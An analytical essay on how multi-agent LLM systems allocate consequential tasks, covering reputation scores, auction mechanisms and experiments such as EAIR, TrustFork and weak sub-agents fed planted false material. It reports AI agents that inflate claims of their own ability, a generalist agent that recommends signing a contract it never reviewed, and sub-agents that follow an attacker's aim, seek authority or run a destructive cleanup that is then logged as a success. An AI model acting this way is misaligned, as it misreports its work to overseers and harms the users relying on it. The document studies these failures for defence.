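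Engineers say a component that produces arbitrary wrong output has a Byzantine fault. The standard defence is to run several copies and follow the majority, assuming the copies fail independently. Three independent agents that are each wrong 15% of the time produce a wrong majority only about 6% of the time. But Mittal points out that models with similar training data and prompts tend to fail on the same inputs. If the three agents always fail together, the majority is wrong 15% of the time, as often as a single agent.

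Agents that are confident but wrong don't fit the lemons model very well. The proofs assume that every agent knows how reliable it is, but these agents sincerely report a mistaken belief. A high cost deters an agent that is deciding whether to lie, but not one that expects to pass the test. A fee, bond or warranty would fail for this reason, so the test has to expose the mistaken agent through its answers.

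### Tests and attestation

More informative advertisements would be a first step. Under Mittal's proposal, an agent would state, for example, that it summarises indemnification clauses correctly about 91% of the time on a named benchmark of a given size and date. It would also state that its accuracy falls on long documents, that the figure applies to one version of the model, and that the claim expires after thirty days. The reference to evidence matters most, because an agent can inflate an unsupported number as easily as a list of skills.

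An allocator can also test a new agent with challenges, which are tasks whose answers the allocator already knows. With the success rates in the simulation, a pass mark of eight out of ten would admit 96% of reliable agents and 10% of unreliable ones. This works well because the two groups' success rates are far apart. As with the newcomer's trials, confirming a very low failure rate takes many more challenges. A model that recognises a test may also do better on it than on the real job.

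It would be wasteful for every allocator to test every agent. Under attestation, an independent party evaluates the agent once and signs a statement of the result, which many allocators can use, though they then have to trust the attester. Mittal would have attesters publish the benchmark they ran and a reproducible transcript in a public log that nobody can rewrite. Certificate Transparency, a system for website security certificates, works on the same principle. It lets others discover false certificates after they are issued, though it can't make the issuers honest. An attester could also post a bond, which would go to a harmed allocator if an audit found inflated results.

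Mittal concedes several weaknesses. A public log lets others detect invented results but not a biased choice of tests. A provider and an attester can profit from colluding until allocators have seen enough failures, and one failure may be too many when the task is consequential. Some abilities take a lot of time or money to retest, so allocators would again have to take the attester's word. They could fall back on their own challenges or on reputation, which means an agent loses future work if it makes a false claim.

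### When the highest claim wins

The lemons model assumes that allocators learn to distrust unverified claims. An allocator that keeps believing them can do worse than one that ignores them. *The Provenance Paradox in Multi-Agent LLM Routing* shows this in a simulation of ten agents whose true quality ranges from 0.45 to 0.95. Seven report their quality almost exactly, and three inflate it by 0.35 to 0.45, which puts their claims above all the others. Over 100 tasks, always choosing the agent with the highest claim gave an average quality of 0.55, compared with 0.68 for choosing at random and 0.95 for an allocator that knew each agent's true quality.

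Choosing an agent at random yields the pool's average quality, so choosing the agent with the highest claim is worse whenever that agent is below average. Whether it is depends on which agents lie and by how much. In 10 of 36 variations of the simulation, following claims was worse than choosing at random, mostly when at least 30% of the agents were dishonest and exaggerated by a moderate or large amount. With few liars or small lies, self-reported scores could still be better than random choice.

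The paper also reports a small test with real models. It used two Claude models and a third version told to answer in one or two sentences. This third version claimed the highest quality and won every task, but its answers averaged 8.90 out of 10, compared with 9.30 for random choice. The test confirms little because it had only ten tasks, one of the competing models was also the judge, and always choosing the best model did no better than choosing at random.

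*The Provenance Paradox in Multi-Agent LLM Routing* proposes labelling each quality score with its source: the agent itself, past performance in the system, a trusted third party or an outside benchmark. An allocator could then ignore scores that agents gave themselves. But the paper's simulation assumes that a verified score equals the agent's true quality, so its result of 0.95 is the best that verification could achieve. Real tests have errors and go out of date, and the proposal doesn't yet include an organisation to do the verifying.

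Giving a task to the agent that claims the most ability can select the wrong agent even when none of them lie. Suppose a specialist knows its limits and always describes its ability as "medium". The other candidates are generalists that are worse at the task, and each has a 10% chance of overrating itself and answering "high". An allocator that follows the highest claim passes over the specialist 41% of the time with 5 generalists, 65% with 10, and 88% with 20. Inviting more bids makes the choice worse because it raises the chance that at least one generalist overrates itself.

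### A qualified reviewer passed over

In the contract review from *EAIR*, a study by researchers at Microsoft and two universities, inflated claims explain less of the misallocation than one might expect. The orchestrator had 12 hours to get a contract for $180,000-a-year software reviewed. The legal, commercial and generalist reviewers rated themselves without seeing each other's bids. The orchestrator condensed the chosen reviewer's report into a fixed template, and the approval agent saw only that summary.

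The instructions put pressure on this choice by telling the orchestrator that meeting deadlines was its main performance measure, that an earlier missed deadline had been flagged, and that it had already spent 85% of its specialist budget. They also led the legal reviewer to hedge and estimate that the work would take several days, while the generalist had an incentive to win work. No prompt suggested deceiving anyone. The researchers ran ten language models three times each under eight conditions, for a total of 240 runs.

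Only the legal reviewer could read the company policy that the decisive clause broke, but it received 37.9% of the reviews, while the generalist received 57.1%. *EAIR* reports detection rates of 84.1% for the legal reviewer and 35.4% for the generalist. These rates appear to be average scores, because 84.1% of the legal reviewer's 91 reviews is 76.5, which isn't a whole number. The scoring allowed half credit, which may explain why the generalist scored as well as it did without access to the policy. Only 75 of the 240 runs fully detected the clause. Some of the gap between the reviewers may also reflect differences between the language models, since those that chose the legal reviewer more often may have been better at reviewing too.

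To check the bids for exaggeration, the researchers had every model review the contract alone in each role. They converted the self-ratings to numbers (0.33 for low, 0.66 for medium and 1 for high) and subtracted the average score across the three defects. The commercial reviewer overrated itself by 0.148. The generalist, which won most of the work, had a gap of almost zero. Its rating was accurate for the contract as a whole but didn't show that it lacked the tool for the most important part. An honest, well-calibrated claim can therefore mislead an allocator if it covers the whole task rather than the part that matters most.

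The researchers also changed one feature of the workflow at a time. The counts below, each out of 30 runs, follow from the differences they report.

| Condition | Runs that passed over the legal reviewer |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 23 |
| Generalist has no incentive to stay busy | 19 |
| Reviewers can revise their bids in competition | 18 |
| Orchestrator sees a registry of verified abilities | 16 |
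| Orchestrator has no time pressure | 6 |

Competition made the generalist's wording more assertive in 12 runs and less assertive in 7, but it didn't increase misrouting. The estimated effect ranges from a drop of 40 percentage points to a rise of 3.3, so competition may have made no difference. The other small changes could also be partly due to chance.

The registry result suggests that verified information is not always enough to get a task to the right agent. In the *Provenance Paradox* simulation, an allocator given the agents' true quality always chose the best one. But in the contract review, the orchestrator could read which reviewer had the relevant ability and still chose another in more than half the runs. The deadline probably explains much of this, since relaxing it cut misrouted reviews from 23 to 6 and raised the average score on the decisive clause from 38% to 72%.

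A late review also does harm, so the orchestrator wasn't necessarily foolish to choose the faster reviewer. If the scores are treated as chances of catching the clause, the legal reviewer is 48.7 percentage points more likely to catch it, and would be the better choice whenever missing the clause did more than about twice as much harm as missing the deadline. The orchestrator's instructions emphasised the deadline, which made the smaller harm, a late review, easier to notice.

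The approval agent usually lacked the information to correct the mistake. The template had no field for the reviewer's identity, which reached the approval agent in only 9 of the 240 runs. In 123 runs, the summary still mentioned a risk but not who had found it or what qualified them to judge it.

*EAIR*'s repair process uses three AI agents. An auditor reads the record of a run and locates the step where it went wrong, a second agent changes the workflow's controls, and a reviewer checks the changes before the researchers run the workflow again. In the run that led to the contract repair, the generalist did no substantive review but recommended signing, and the summary then described the contract as reviewed with no open risk. The repaired workflow blocks signing without evidence of a legal review covering every important topic in the current contract.

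All 20 contracts in the retest were defective and the repaired workflow escalated them all, so a workflow that never signed anything would also have passed. *EAIR* doesn't report whether the orchestrator chose the legal reviewer more often after the repair. The researchers repaired four other workflows in the same way. Across all five, the original failure recurred in 3 of 100 runs, and new audits raised 30 other concerns. None of the recurrences or concerns involved the contract review.

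### Trust in a label

An orchestrator may also judge a sub-agent by a label, such as the name of the model it runs on. Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* with a benchmark called TrustFork. Each of its 1,890 tasks gives an orchestrator four sub-agents, three that serve the user and one with a risky goal. Depending on the task, the risky sub-agent ignores a danger, follows an attacker's aim or tries to gain authority. Ignoring a danger resembles carelessness more than hostility.

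The orchestrator may see each sub-agent's model, its tier (top or cheaper) or whether it belongs to the orchestrator's model family. Some tasks hide these labels and others swap them. Mao and colleagues collected 27,826 valid runs from 16 systems built from eight orchestrators and three harnesses. A harness is the software that connects a model to its tools and sub-agents.

In one run, a user asked for more disk space, and an installed cleaning tool was set to delete far more than it should. The orchestrator let a sub-agent falsely labeled as same-family run the tool. The sub-agent that really came from the same family only inspected the tool. Another checked the result after the files were gone, and the system still recorded the task as a success.

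Swapping the family labels made orchestrators nearly three times as likely to obtain the risky sub-agent's response. Better information didn't reliably correct this. Even when orchestrators had to consult all four sub-agents, a safer response was available in 84.0% of tasks but decided the outcome in only 25.0%. When another sub-agent contradicted the risky response, orchestrators still acted on it in 72.0% of cases on average.

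That last figure is less alarming than it looks. It is an unweighted average of the 16 systems, whose rates ranged from 48% to 100%, and it seems to cover only the runs in which a contradiction arose. Mao and colleagues count 760 runs in which the risky sub-agent kept its authority after a contradiction, less than 3% of the total. The system with a rate of 100% also had one of the lowest scores for harm at the end of the task. A language model did most of the judging, and it agreed fairly well with experts on a sample of 96 runs, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.72 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance).

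In the pairs of runs that Mao and colleagues describe in detail, the group of sub-agents changes along with the label, so the different outcomes may not come from the label alone.

If models from one family fail less often on average, a label naming the family is useful evidence about a sub-agent that the allocator knows nothing else about. Relying on a label becomes a problem when the label is false or when the allocator gives it more weight than evidence about the task at hand. Of the three defences that Mao and colleagues tried, hiding the labels helped most consistently. Requiring a check before any action helped only when the harness returned enough evidence to the orchestrator. But if the labels are accurate, hiding them stops the allocator from using them to find the stronger model.

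Planting a false label is a form of exploitation. But even without an attacker, an orchestrator that trusts agents from its own model family too much could give a high-stakes task to a careless one instead of a better agent from another family.

### Tasks that nobody claims

When agents choose their own tasks, they may leave a consequential one unclaimed. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) includes a task-avoidance game in which agents don't take on unattractive but necessary steps. *EAIR* lists, but doesn't test, a related risk in which a difficult contract passes between procurement, legal and finance, and each treats the review as another department's job. The approval chain then signs the contract without anyone having reviewed it.

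This can happen even if every agent is competent and wants the work done. Suppose a tedious safety check costs whoever does it 1 unit, while each agent loses 4 units if nobody does it. Every agent would do the check if it were alone, but each would prefer to leave it to someone else. Game theorists call this the volunteer's dilemma. If n identical agents decide independently and all follow the same strategy, then in equilibrium each leaves the check alone with a probability q that makes both choices equally costly:

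1 = 4 × q^(n − 1)

If each of n agents skips the check with probability q, the chance that nobody does it is qⁿ, which is about 6% with two agents, 18% with five and 21% with ten. Adding capable agents makes the check less likely to happen, because each agent is more likely to skip it when there are more colleagues to rely on. Language models may not behave like the ideal players this calculation assumes, so the figures show the direction of the effect, not its size in real systems.

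A task that no agent claims at first may eventually go to the wrong one. If agents earn credit for each task they finish, the fastest and most capable ones lose the most credit by taking a slow, difficult job, so they have a reason to pick easier tasks. That leaves the difficult job to an idle agent, which may be free because it is bad at the work.

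## Allocation rules that take price, reliability and stakes into account

*The Contract Net Protocol* (Smith, 1980) introduces the bidding system mentioned earlier, in which networked computers share out the parts of a problem. The computer with a task to assign, called the manager, broadcasts a short description of the task, the conditions a bidder must meet, the information a bid must contain and a deadline. An idle computer bids on the announcement that suits it best among those whose conditions it meets. The manager ranks the bids and awards the contract as soon as it has a satisfactory bid.

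Smith left the meaning of "satisfactory" to the user because it depends on the task. In his example, a simulated network of sensors maps road traffic. The managers pick bidders whose positions and sensor types together cover an area, and they do not consider price. A user could make reliability a condition for bidding, but the protocol has no general rule for comparing bids.

Sandholm (1993) proposed a cost-based rule for delivery companies that trade jobs. A dispatch centre announces a delivery and the most it will pay, other centres bid the amount the delivery would add to their costs, and the lowest bid wins. Cost can be the only criterion because each centre must check, before bidding, that it could still make all its deliveries if it won every contract it had bid for.

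If bidders can fail, the lowest price may be a bad deal. Suppose a task is worth 100 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. One agent charges 5 and succeeds half the time, so hiring it yields 45 on average (0.5 × 100 − 5). Another charges 8 and succeeds 95% of the time, which yields 87. Choosing the lower bid saves 3 on the fee but leaves the allocator 42 worse off on average.

### Why ordinary auctions break down

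To choose the agent with the highest expected yield, the allocator has to know each agent's cost and chance of success. Auctions can get agents to report their costs honestly. In a Vickrey auction for a task, the lowest bidder wins but receives the second-lowest price. An agent's bid affects whether it wins but not how much it receives for winning, so it gains nothing by misstating its cost. Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanisms extend this idea to many tasks by paying each agent according to how much its participation benefits everyone else.

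*Trust-Based Mechanisms for Robust and Efficient Task Allocation* (Ramchurn, Mezzetti et al., 2009) shows how this stops working when agents may fail. In the paper's example, a film company values an image-rendering job at 300 and has three bidders.

| Bidder | Cost | Chance of success | Expected value minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 50% | 50 |
| 2 | 150 | 90% | 120 |
| 3 | 200 | 100% | 100 |

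Bidder 2 should get the job. Suppose the company asks each bidder for its cost and chance of success, then pays the winner the expected value of the winner's work minus what the best rival would have contributed. If everyone is honest, bidder 2 receives 270 − 100 = 170 and makes a profit of 20.

But bidder 1 can claim that it never fails. Its apparent contribution then rises to 200, so it wins and receives 300 − 120 = 180 for work that costs it 100. The company pays 180 for an even chance of 300, so it expects to lose 30, whereas with bidder 2 it would have expected to gain 100. Bidders lose nothing by exaggerating because the company bears the loss from failure, so every bidder does best to claim certain success.

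The remedy, which Ramchurn and colleagues credit to Porter and colleagues (2008), is to decide the payment after the work is done. If the job succeeds, the winner receives 300 minus the best rival's contribution. If it fails, the winner pays the company the amount of that contribution. Bidder 1 would then receive 180 half the time and pay 120 the other half, for an average of 30, which is 70 less than its costs. Bidder 2 would receive 200 when it succeeds and pay 100 when it fails, for the same average of 170 as before.

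### Asking every agent about every other

Payment by result deters lies, but it still relies on bidders knowing their own chances of success. In a variation of the film example, a contractor sincerely believes that its images are good enough while the company thinks they are not. Ramchurn and colleagues therefore ask every agent to estimate every agent's chance of success, including its own. The allocator combines the estimates into a trust score, for example a weighted average. For a single task, it then chooses the agent with the highest value of

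value of the task × trust − cost

This gives agents a new way to cheat, by giving their rivals falsely low estimates. Suppose two agents can do a task worth 1 at no cost, and the average estimate is 0.7 for agent 1 and 0.8 for agent 2. If agent 1 lowers its estimate of agent 2 from 1 to 0, agent 2's average falls to 0.3 and agent 1 wins. Under a simple extension of payment by result, agent 1 earns an expected 0.1 by lying, compared with nothing if it had been honest.

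Ramchurn and colleagues solve this by paying every agent, including the losers, more if the winner succeeds than if it fails. Each payment is reduced by an amount that the agent's own reports can't change. An agent then does best when the task goes to the most suitable agent, even if that is a rival. The researchers prove that honest reporting is optimal under this rule and leads to the best allocation according to the agents' combined estimates. The proof assumes that each agent takes the others' estimates as true. Without that assumption, honesty is optimal only if the other agents are honest as well.

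Paying losers can be expensive, especially if the allocator wants weak agents to take part. In one example with two agents and a task worth 1, the allocator sets payments so that even agents with a 30% chance of success expect no loss. Its expected payments can then reach 1, but the task succeeds at most 80% of the time, so the allocator may lose 0.2 on average. If it stops trying to include agents with less than a 60% chance of success, its expected payments are at most 0.4. Computing the best allocation can also be slow. The researchers' program needed up to a minute for 50 agents and 6 tasks, and hours for 70 agents and 8 tasks.

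The formula's main weakness for consequential tasks is that it values a failed task at zero. The film company loses the benefit of the images but suffers no further damage. An allocator using this formula would treat a botched rendering job and a deleted database alike if success were worth the same in both cases.

### Payment after verification and attitudes to risk

In *Efficient Task Collaboration with Execution Uncertainty*, Zhao, Ramchurn and Jennings (2015) let agents attach any value to an outcome, including a negative one, so their model can represent harm. In their example, two agents can deliver a parcel in relay, or agent 2 can deliver it alone with a 50% chance of success. Only agent 2 benefits from the delivery, which is worth 1 to it. Agent 1 can't carry out its leg of the relay. Under a standard VCG-type payment based on the agents' reports, agent 1 can claim it is certain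 to succeed and collect a payment of 1, even though the parcel never arrives.

With payment after verified execution, agent 1 would have to pay 0.5 for this lie, which is the expected value that agent 2 could have produced alone. Zhao and colleagues prove that such payments make honest reporting an equilibrium for every possible set of agents if and only if everyone is risk-neutral about success and failure. Risk-neutral means that, for a chance of success p,

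value of the assignment = p × value if it succeeds + (1 − p) × value if it fails

Expected harm has this form. It doesn't matter how large the harm is, as long as the allocator cares only about the average.

Otherwise, an agent can gain by overstating its chance of success. Suppose a cautious allocator values a chance p of success at p² and has a safe alternative worth 0.7. It values an agent that succeeds 80% of the time at only 0.64, so it should choose the safe alternative. But the payment rule would give the agent 0.3 for a success and charge it 0.7 for a failure, for an expected profit of 0.1. If the agent claims a 90% chance of success, the allocator values it at 0.81 and gives it the task.

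This limits the result for consequential tasks, where it would be most useful. Allocators have good reason to be cautious about these tasks, and an allocator that refuses to risk a loss above some threshold is not risk-neutral. It can still pay by verified result, but the guarantee that agents will be honest no longer holds.

Verification also has to detect the failure. An agent that returns a fluent but wrong contract summary would collect the payment for success until somebody checked the summary. The agent must also be able to pay for its failures. If a failure does 10,000 units of harm and the agent owns 50, it can lose at most 50 and others bear the rest, so a modest fee may tempt it to take the risk.

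An orchestrator's sub-agents usually own nothing and submit no bids. The operator pays for their compute, so it has a reason to choose cheap ones.

### When a cheap sub-agent is worth it

Smaller models often cost a tenth as much per token (the unit of text by which providers charge), according to Wang and Mannby (2026), in *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*. Suppose a cheap sub-agent saves $0.50 per task but fails 3 percentage points more often than a strong one. It is worth using as long as the saving exceeds the added expected loss, so the break-even point is

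break-even stakes = saving per task / increase in failure rate = $0.50 / 0.03 ≈ $16.67

The cheap sub-agent is a better choice than the strong one only when the stakes are below this level. The stakes include the lost benefit of the task as well as any damage. If high-stakes tasks are also harder, so that the gap in failure rates is 10 percentage points, the break-even level falls to $5.

Many systems use a router, a program that decides which model handles each request. A router tuned to average quality can choose the wrong model for the few tasks that matter most. If 990 of 1,000 tasks have stakes of $5 and the other 10 have stakes of $1,000, those 10 tasks make up only 1% of the average but about two-thirds of the total stakes.

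| Rule | Saving | Added expected loss | Net gain | Rise in average failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong sub-agent for everything | $0 | $0 | $0 | 0 |
| Cheap sub-agent for everything | $500 | $448.50 | $51.50 | 3 points |
| Cheap sub-agent for the 990 small tasks only | $495 | $148.50 | $346.50 | 2.97 points |

The operator does better to keep the ten consequential tasks away from the cheap sub-agent, because using it for them saves only $5 and adds $300 of expected loss. This is hard to see from averages. The average task has stakes of $14.95, so the operator still comes out slightly ahead by sending everything to the cheap sub-agent, and the average failure rate differs by only 0.03 points between the two rules. The router would need an estimate of each task's stakes to find the better rule.

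The saving also depends on how much text a task involves, which may have little to do with its stakes. Having a weak agent write a long summary of old meeting notes may save more than having it check a bank account number, so a router that maximizes savings may still give weak agents the tasks where mistakes would do the most harm.

### An experiment with weak sub-agents

Wang and Mannby tested what happens when a strong orchestrator relies on a weaker model to read evidence. They wrote 180 short items about fictional people and events, each with a question that had two possible answers. A store of files held the true record and planted false material that a careful reader could detect. They counted an error as harmful when a system answered correctly without the false material but incorrectly with it.

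They used two commercial coding tools, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and a simple harness of their own. The orchestrator either read the files itself or had to rely on a sub-agent, which ran on a model of the same tier as the orchestrator's or on a weaker one.

| System | Orchestrator reads the files | Same-tier sub-agent | Weaker sub-agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 1 of 180 | 0 of 180 | 20 of 180 (11%) |
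| Codex | 0 of 180 | 1 of 180 | 44 of 180 (24%) |
| Researchers' harness | 0 of 540 | 11 of 540 (2%) | 553 of 900 (61%) |

Same-tier sub-agents hardly ever made these errors, which suggests that delegation itself was not the cause. When a second control kept the weaker sub-agents but removed the false material, neither commercial tool made an error on any of the 180 items. The researchers' harness also compared different sub-agents under the same orchestrator, Claude Opus 4.6, which made 4 errors in 180 when its sub-agent was another copy of itself and between 98 and 148 with three weaker models.

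Another possible cause is the wording of the instructions. When an orchestrator delegates, it writes its own instructions and tends to ask for a summary, whereas the researchers asked the orchestrator directly to choose between two answers. Wang and Mannby could match the wording only in their own harness. But same-tier sub-agents also worked from improvised instructions, so the wording alone can't explain the gap in the commercial tools.

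The sub-agent's weakness is therefore the main cause, though other factors contribute. With another kind of false material, Claude Code made errors in 75 of 180 cases. The orchestrator had noticed the warning signs in all 180 when it read the files itself, but the weaker sub-agent's reports mentioned them in only 96. The orchestrator got 21 of those 96 cases wrong (22%), compared with 64% of the cases where the report omitted the signs. Evidently, a strong orchestrator can misjudge evidence reported by a sub-agent that it would have judged correctly if it had read the files itself.

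The paper's title somewhat overstates the result. When the weaker model in Claude Code read this second kind of material alone, it made 136 errors in 180. The full system made 75, so it was considerably safer than its weakest member. In the Claude Code and Codex rows of the table, however, the system came close to the weaker model's error rate.

Some false material also fooled the strong orchestrators. In one Codex test, the orchestrator was wrong 172 times out of 180 when it read the files itself. Replacing a weak sub-agent with one as strong as the orchestrator would have prevented almost none of the errors, so the expected harm was high but little of it was excess harm. Choosing the weaker model is a misallocation only when a stronger one would have caught the problem.

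The experiment doesn't measure how often a cheap sub-agent fails in ordinary use, because somebody has to plant the false material first. In the Claude Code row, the weaker sub-agent added 11 percentage points of error, which would put the break-even for a $0.50 saving at $4.50. If only one task in a hundred involved such material and the two sub-agents were otherwise equal, the break-even would be $450. The researchers also forced the orchestrators to delegate, by removing their file tools in Claude Code and by instructing them to delegate in Codex. The attack did not work in a code repository, where checking the original takes a single search.

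Operators may be able to keep a cheap sub-agent and avoid most of the harm. In a small test with 40 runs per condition, the system made 15 errors without a safeguard. It made 3 when a verifier required the sub-agent to quote the original record, 1 when the verifier was told only that the files might be unreliable, and none when the orchestrator had to read the record itself. Reading the record costs more, but the orchestrator could reserve this step for tasks above the break-even point.

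### The minimum reliability for a task

All these rules compare agents with each other, and the best of them may still not be good enough. Let v be the value of success, c the harm of failure and p the chance that the agent succeeds. If leaving the task undone is worth zero, assigning it is better only when

p × v − (1 − p) × c > 0

which means that

p > c / (v + c)

If success is worth 100 units and failure does 100 units of harm, an agent must succeed more than half the time for its expected benefit to exceed its expected harm. The minimum rises to 90.9% if failure does 1,000 units of harm, and to 99.0% if it does 10,000. An agent that succeeds 95% of the time is therefore well above the minimum when failure does 100 units of harm, but below it when failure does 10,000.

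An agent's price k raises the minimum success probability for assigning it a task to (c + k) / (v + c). If leaving the task undone does harm u, the minimum falls by u / (v + c). In the earlier example of three weak agents, failing at the largest task did harm of 100, leaving it undone did harm of 20, and success had no value beyond avoiding harm. The minimum was therefore 80%, and none of the agents, which succeeded 60% to 70% of the time, should have received that task.

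An agent that clears the minimum is acceptable but may not be the best choice. The allocator should pick the agent with the highest value of

p × v − (1 − p) × c − price

and leave the task undone if no agent's value is above zero. The table applies this to the two agents from the start of the section and a third that charges 20 and succeeds 99% of the time. Success is worth 100 throughout.

| Harm if the task fails | Price 5, succeeds 50% | Price 8, succeeds 95% | Price 20, succeeds 99% | Best choice |
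|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | 87 | 79 | The agent that charges 8 |
| 1,000 | −455 | 37 | 69 | The agent that charges 20 |
| 10,000 | −4,955 | −413 | −21 | Leave the task undone |

The agents are the same in every row, but the right choice changes twice as the stakes rise. In every row, the lowest-price rule would pick the first agent, and a rule that considers price and reliability but assigns no loss to failure would pick the second.

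As in the earlier example of a newcomer, confirming such high reliability takes hundreds of trials, so the allocator will often have to rely on an estimate from the agent's past work. Near the threshold, even a small error in this estimate matters a lot. If failure causes 10,000 units of harm, an allocator that overestimates the agent's reliability by one percentage point underestimates the expected harm by about 100 units, which is as much as success is worth.

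### Safe Bilevel Delegation

*Safe Bilevel Delegation (SBD)* would adjust how much authority a sub-agent gets while the system is running. A number from 0 to 1, the delegation degree, describes this authority. At 0 the sub-agent only makes a recommendation, and at 1 it acts without review. A neural network looks at the current situation, such as a patient's condition, and sets a weight λ for safety. The system then chooses a sub-agent and a delegation degree to minimise

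λ × share of unsafe decisions + (1 − λ) × loss from incomplete or poor work

The chance of an unsafe decision must also stay below a limit, such as 5%, in every situation.

Stakes enter this formula only indirectly. The designers can define stricter limits for critically ill patients, and the network can give safety more weight when a patient gets worse. But the safety term counts unsafe decisions regardless of how much harm each does. A limit of 5% allows an expected harm of up to 5 units per decision if an unsafe decision does 100 units of harm, and up to 500 if it does 10,000. To keep the expected harm constant, the operator would have to lower the limit in proportion to the stakes, to 0.05% in the second case.

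How the network learns λ is also a problem. It is supposed to raise λ in dangerous situations and lower it in routine ones, but its stated training objective is the same weighted sum that λ appears in. If full human control is always safe, the network can reduce the sum to zero by setting λ to 1 everywhere and never letting a sub-agent act alone, so the objective doesn't reward it for telling dangerous situations from routine ones.

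The paper proves that a higher safety weight never makes the chosen policy less safe, with safety again measured by the share of unsafe decisions. It reports no experiments, only a plan to test the method on hospital records, share prices and students' exercises, so there is no evidence yet that the network would learn sensible weights.

### DART's suitability score

Kumal, Liu and Xu (2026), in *DART*, did test their allocation rule, though mostly in simulation. Their system gives each agent a suitability score for each task:

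suitability = a × match + b × reputation × match − d × workload

Match measures how well the agent's skills fit the task, reputation summarises its past performance, and workload is the share of its capacity already in use. All three lie between 0 and 1, and the weights a, b and d add up to 1. The score has no term for stakes. The system rates each task's complexity, but the rating depends on the task's place in the workflow and affects workload and rewards, so a simple task that could do great harm would get no special treatment.

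The selection method makes this worse. In the paper's overview, the highest-scoring agent receives the task, but the detailed algorithm draws an agent at random, with probability proportional to e raised to the power of its score (a softmax). Because the highest and lowest possible scores differ by 1, the best agent can be at most e, or about 2.7, times as likely to get a task as the worst. With the 19 agents in the main simulation, even an agent with the highest possible score, competing against 18 with the lowest, would have only a 13% chance of getting a given task.

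Some randomness is useful for routine work because it lets the system learn about agents it would otherwise ignore, but it is an unnecessary risk for a consequential task. Before the draw, multiplying the scores by a number that grows with the stakes would fix this. With a factor of 10, the best agent could be up to 22,000 times as likely to be chosen as the worst.

Kumal and colleagues ran five simulations of 150 tasks each. The success rate was 89.1% when the system matched agents by skill alone, 90.4% when it also considered reputation, 90.9% when it added workload, and 93.3% with the full set of rewards, penalties and checks. The standard deviations across runs were about 2 to 3 points, so the gain at each step may be partly due to chance. The tasks had three levels of difficulty but no assigned stakes, and the success rate counted every failure equally.

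In another simulation, three of 22 agents began to corrupt their work at round 30. The system removed all three by round 50, and its checks blocked 99.3% of the corrupted results. The allocation rule contributed little, since the three agents received 12.4% of the tasks in the first 50 rounds and drawing at random from the agents still in the pool would have given them about 11%. Checks on finished work provided most of the protection, but they come too late if an agent's action can't be undone.

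### When the best agent is busy

DART subtracts workload from an agent's score because even the best agent can't do every task. Smith also saw load balancing as part of the allocation problem, and in the Contract Net only idle computers bid. Both rules reduce delays, but neither reserves the best agent for the tasks that need it. If the most reliable computer is busy with a trivial job when a consequential task is announced, a weaker one may win the contract before the reliable one is free.

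DART's workload penalty can have the same effect. Suppose the three weights are equal, and a specialist has a match of 0.9, a reputation of 0.8 and a workload of 0.8, while an idle generalist has a match of 0.6 and a reputation of 0.5. The specialist scores 0.27 and the generalist 0.30, so the generalist is slightly more likely to get the task, however much a failure would cost.

An allocation rule still needs to consider workload, because waiting times rise steeply as an agent approaches its capacity. In the simplest queueing model, tasks arrive at random, take varying times and wait their turn. If an agent in this model can finish an average of 10 tasks an hour and receives 9, a new task waits an average of 54 minutes before the agent starts it. If the agent receives only 5 an hour, the average wait is 6 minutes.

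Suppose this agent fails 2% of the time, an idle colleague fails 10% of the time, and each hour of delay costs 8 units for any task. Sending a task to the better agent reduces expected harm by 8% of the task's stakes but costs 7.2 units in waiting. An allocator that considers one task at a time would therefore send the better agent every task with stakes above 90.

But each task also delays those behind it. In this model, adding a task to the better agent's stream increases total waiting time by 9.9 hours, of which only 0.9 is the task's own wait. The total loss from the delay is 79.2 units, so the better agent should take an extra task only if its stakes are above 990. An allocator that considers only each task's own wait will send the best agent too much work, and high-stakes tasks will wait behind low-stakes ones.

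The allocator can reduce this problem by letting high-stakes tasks go first, but that doesn't help if the agent can't interrupt a long job or if several such tasks arrive together. Reserving some of the best agent's time for these tasks is safer. The agent will then sometimes sit idle while weaker agents do routine work that it could have done better, and an operator who measures only average quality or how busy the agents are will see this as waste.

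## How trust and reputation steer consequential tasks

The allocation rules above need an estimate of each agent's reliability, which usually comes from its past work. Trust is one allocator's estimate of whether an agent will do a particular task properly, and reputation is a record or score that many allocators share. An allocator relying on either can give a consequential task to the wrong agent if most of the evidence comes from tasks of a different kind.

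### The beta reputation system

Audun Jøsang and Roslan Ismail introduced a classic score, the beta reputation system, in 2002. For an agent with s successes and f failures,

score = (s + 1) / (s + f + 2)

The formula assumes that every reliability between 0 and 1 is equally likely before any results come in. The score is the mean of the Beta distribution that describes what the allocator should believe after seeing the results. A newcomer scores 0.5, and an agent with a single success scores 0.67 instead of 1, so a short record can't produce an extreme score.

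Suppose an agent has succeeded at 97 trivial tasks and one consequential task, and has failed at two consequential tasks. If scores are calculated as (successes + 1)/(tasks + 2), its overall score is 99/102, or about 0.97, but its score on consequential tasks alone is 2/5, or 0.40. For a new task with stakes of 100, the overall score implies an expected harm of about 3, and the consequential score implies 60. An allocator choosing between this agent and one known to fail 10% of the time would choose this agent if it used the overall score, and the other if it used the consequential score.

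The overall score does not reflect stakes because a misplaced comma and a deleted database each count as one failure. The reputation term in DART's suitability score has the same limitation.

### Relevance and sample size

The score of 0.40 is more relevant to the new task, but it rests on only three results. Under the system's assumptions, there is a 95% chance that the agent's true reliability on consequential tasks is between 7% and 81%. This range is too wide to calculate expected harm precisely, but the score is still informative because the chance that the agent succeeds at more than 90% of consequential tasks is below 0.4%.

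An allocator can compromise by counting each trivial result as a fraction of a consequential one.

| Weight of each trivial result | Agent's score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 |
| 0.01 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.94 |
| 1 | 0.97 |

Even at a weight of 0.1, the 97 trivial successes count as 9.7 results and outweigh the three results that matter most. The right weight depends on how well success at trivial tasks predicts success at consequential ones. The allocator can't learn this from one agent's record and would have to compare many agents that have done both kinds of task.

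Weighting results by their stakes would make the allocator far too confident in the score. If the trivial tasks have stakes of 1 and the consequential ones stakes of 100, the weighted score is 198/399, or about 0.50. This is closer to the score on consequential tasks, but the formula counts three consequential results as if they were 300.

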